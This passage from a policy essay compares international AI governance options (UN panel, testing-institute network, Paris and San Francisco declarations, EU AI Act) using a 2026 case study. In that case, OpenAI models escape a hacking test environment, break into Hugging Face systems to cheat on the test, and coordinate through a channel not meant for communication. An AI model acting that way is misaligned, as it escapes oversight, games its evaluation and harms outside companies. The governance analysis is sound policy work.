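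The United States is willing to cooperate on protecting AI secrets. In November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration as an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology. An agency with equally strict security would have a better chance of American support. However, a government that has just promised to keep sensitive technology from leaking would closely scrutinise any agency with Chinese staff.

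Working groups of regulators would meet less resistance. The AI Board has permanent sub-groups in which national authorities compare their work. If one country restricts an AI system and another objects, the Commission can settle the dispute. Regulators could still compare test results and agree on common methods without a body like the Commission. Bank regulators have done this since 1974 in the Basel Committee, which has no treaty and cannot bind its members. American and Chinese regulators both belong to it. Most members put its standards into national law, though often late and with changes. One practical problem for AI is that the United States has a federal institute that tests models but no federal regulator for frontier AI.

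### From questions to remedies

The Commission's steps escalate from questions to tests to remedies, and states have already accepted a similar process in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member that doubts another's conduct can ask for an explanation, which is due within ten days, and can request a challenge inspection if the doubt remains.

An AI treaty could set a deadline for each step and have the agency's staff tell all members when a company or government refused one. A refusal would not lead to a fine, as it can in the EU, but other governments could consider it when deciding whether to allow the company's products or certify its home country. American and Chinese officials would probably accept the questions more easily than the testing, but refusing after several reasonable questions would be harder to defend than refusing a surprise inspection.

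### What governments have already set up

The UN has had its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, since August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. The secretary-general proposed them after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States against. The appointments are a useful precedent for an agency because no great power could veto them.

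The UN panel writes annual reports and shorter briefs, but covers only non-military AI. It cannot demand documents from a company or require anyone to act on its findings. *International AI Institutions* cites a concern from Bak-Coleman et al. that restricted access to data would make research harder for such a body than for the UN's climate panel. Others worry that governments would politicise it.

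On 21 September 2026 the UN panel published its first brief, about the break-in at Hugging Face. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the panel found three conditions for losing control had occurred together: a goal that the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel also found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, is also a member of the EU's panel, so the two could easily share expertise. The brief came about two months after the break-in, which is quick for a scientific report, but an alarm would need to come sooner.

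National testing institutes have had their own network since November 2024. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten initial members included the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. Members have tested models together, including AI agents, to find out why different teams get different results. This joint testing is closer to the everyday work of an agency than anything the UN has, but the network cannot make a company hand over a model.

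In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) prefer such networks to a central agency. They argue that AI changes too quickly for one institution, and that several overlapping groups can try different approaches and keep working if one fails. They also expect closer cooperation among allies than between the United States and China. Their case is persuasive for testing methods but less so for alerts, because a loose network has no staff whose job is to warn members that a company in one of their countries may be dangerous.

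The most recent agreement is the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. According to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), the declaration remains open to new signatories, which may explain why some press reports named only six countries.

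The signatories promise to develop a common framework for testing frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also want to agree on how to classify incidents and to share information about serious ones. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting models down, "including during training and internal use". That covers the period before release, where the AI Act is least clear. The commitment to outside testing is weaker, since companies need to support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

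Unlike the September appeal, the declaration has the support of two permanent members of the Security Council, France and Britain. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc also reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the declaration as too weak. It sets no common limit on risk, and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for sharing incident reports would help. An agency could serve as that mechanism, but nobody has promised to create one.

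### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Two of them, including its flagship Sol, escaped the test environment through a flaw in another company's software that the company did not know about. Stan reports that they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to cheat on the test. The UN panel's brief describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a tool that was not meant for communication. Some of their activity reached a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

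Earlier, in May, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software code. According to Soares, OpenAI did not report this accident to the AI Office, although officials in Brussels considered a report necessary. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) says that OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the break-in at Hugging Face. It argues that the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones.

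The Commission can now investigate OpenAI and order remedies. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators could ask a company to restrict its models' internet access until it had fixed the safety problems. He was less confident about removing a model from the market, because the company could say it had shut that model down and was using another.

All of this assumes the Act applies. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2 also excludes research and testing before release, though it does not exclude "testing in real world conditions". OpenAI could argue that it was running a laboratory test and never meant the agents to reach a real company, but the Commission could answer that they did reach one.

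The Commission told Soares that providers' duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases. The Act's introductory recitals offer some support for this, because they exempt a company's internal use of its own model only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed out to Soares that the Act is a product law built around putting things on the market.

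The two models may also need different answers. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI could hardly claim it was still a research model. An unreleased model would be a much harder case for the Commission. The break-in came before the Commission's power to fine took effect on 2 August, so a fine would probably have to be for something OpenAI did or failed to do after that date, such as withholding information or leaving the same weakness in place.

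### The same case before an international agency

Suppose an international agency had existed in spring 2026 with only the parts described above, and that the United States was a member.

| Stage | What the agency could do itself | What it would need from the US government |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Keep a register of large models | A law requiring OpenAI to give notice, and permission to share it |
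| May, after the RubyGems accident | Accept a report from RubyGems or a whistleblower and warn other laboratories | A way to get a report from OpenAI if the company said nothing |
| July, after the break-in | Tell all members how the agents escaped, and let the scientific panel vote on an alert | Consent to release details that it considered sensitive for national security |
| Two weeks after an alert | Send OpenAI questions and publish any refusal to answer | A legal duty for OpenAI to answer |
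| August | Test OpenAI's released models through ordinary paid access | Entry to the laboratory and its unreleased models, with visas and any export licences for foreign staff |
| September | Recommend changes to OpenAI's tests | An order that OpenAI had to obey |

The agency could have made the most difference in May, when a prompt report on RubyGems would have given other laboratories, and perhaps OpenAI itself, about two months to check their test environments. The agency would only have needed to know about the accident and pass on a warning, without proving that anyone had broken a rule.

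This may not have been enough, for two reasons. OpenAI did not report the May accident to the AI Office, which was about to gain the power to fine it, so it might also have ignored an agency that could never fine it. And according to Huxiu, OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communication between the agents in May but let training continue, so a warning from outside might have helped less.

Reports from victims would help with the first problem. RubyGems and Hugging Face had no reason to protect OpenAI, and an agency could accept their reports without asking OpenAI or the American government. Employees could also report accidents if their own country's law protected whistleblowers. Neither kind of report would force OpenAI to change its tests, but both would make it harder to keep an accident secret.

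By August the agency would depend on the US government for nearly everything except publicity. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, so even a willing company might need a licence before it let some inspectors see how a model works. If the agency recommended that OpenAI cut its test models off from the internet, only American authorities could order it to do so in an American laboratory. Other members could restrict OpenAI's products in their own markets, as the EU can, but this would not directly stop a dangerous test in California.

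If the United States stayed out, the agency could still collect reports from victims, test released models and warn its members. It would learn much less about unreleased models, unless companies cooperated voluntarily or the EU found a lawful way to share what it had obtained under the AI Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax", and that Henna Virkkunen promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November, after the congressional elections, Brussels was again looking at the chances of a global deal. A new Congress could pass the reporting duties an agency would need, but the president would have to sign them or Congress would have to override a veto.
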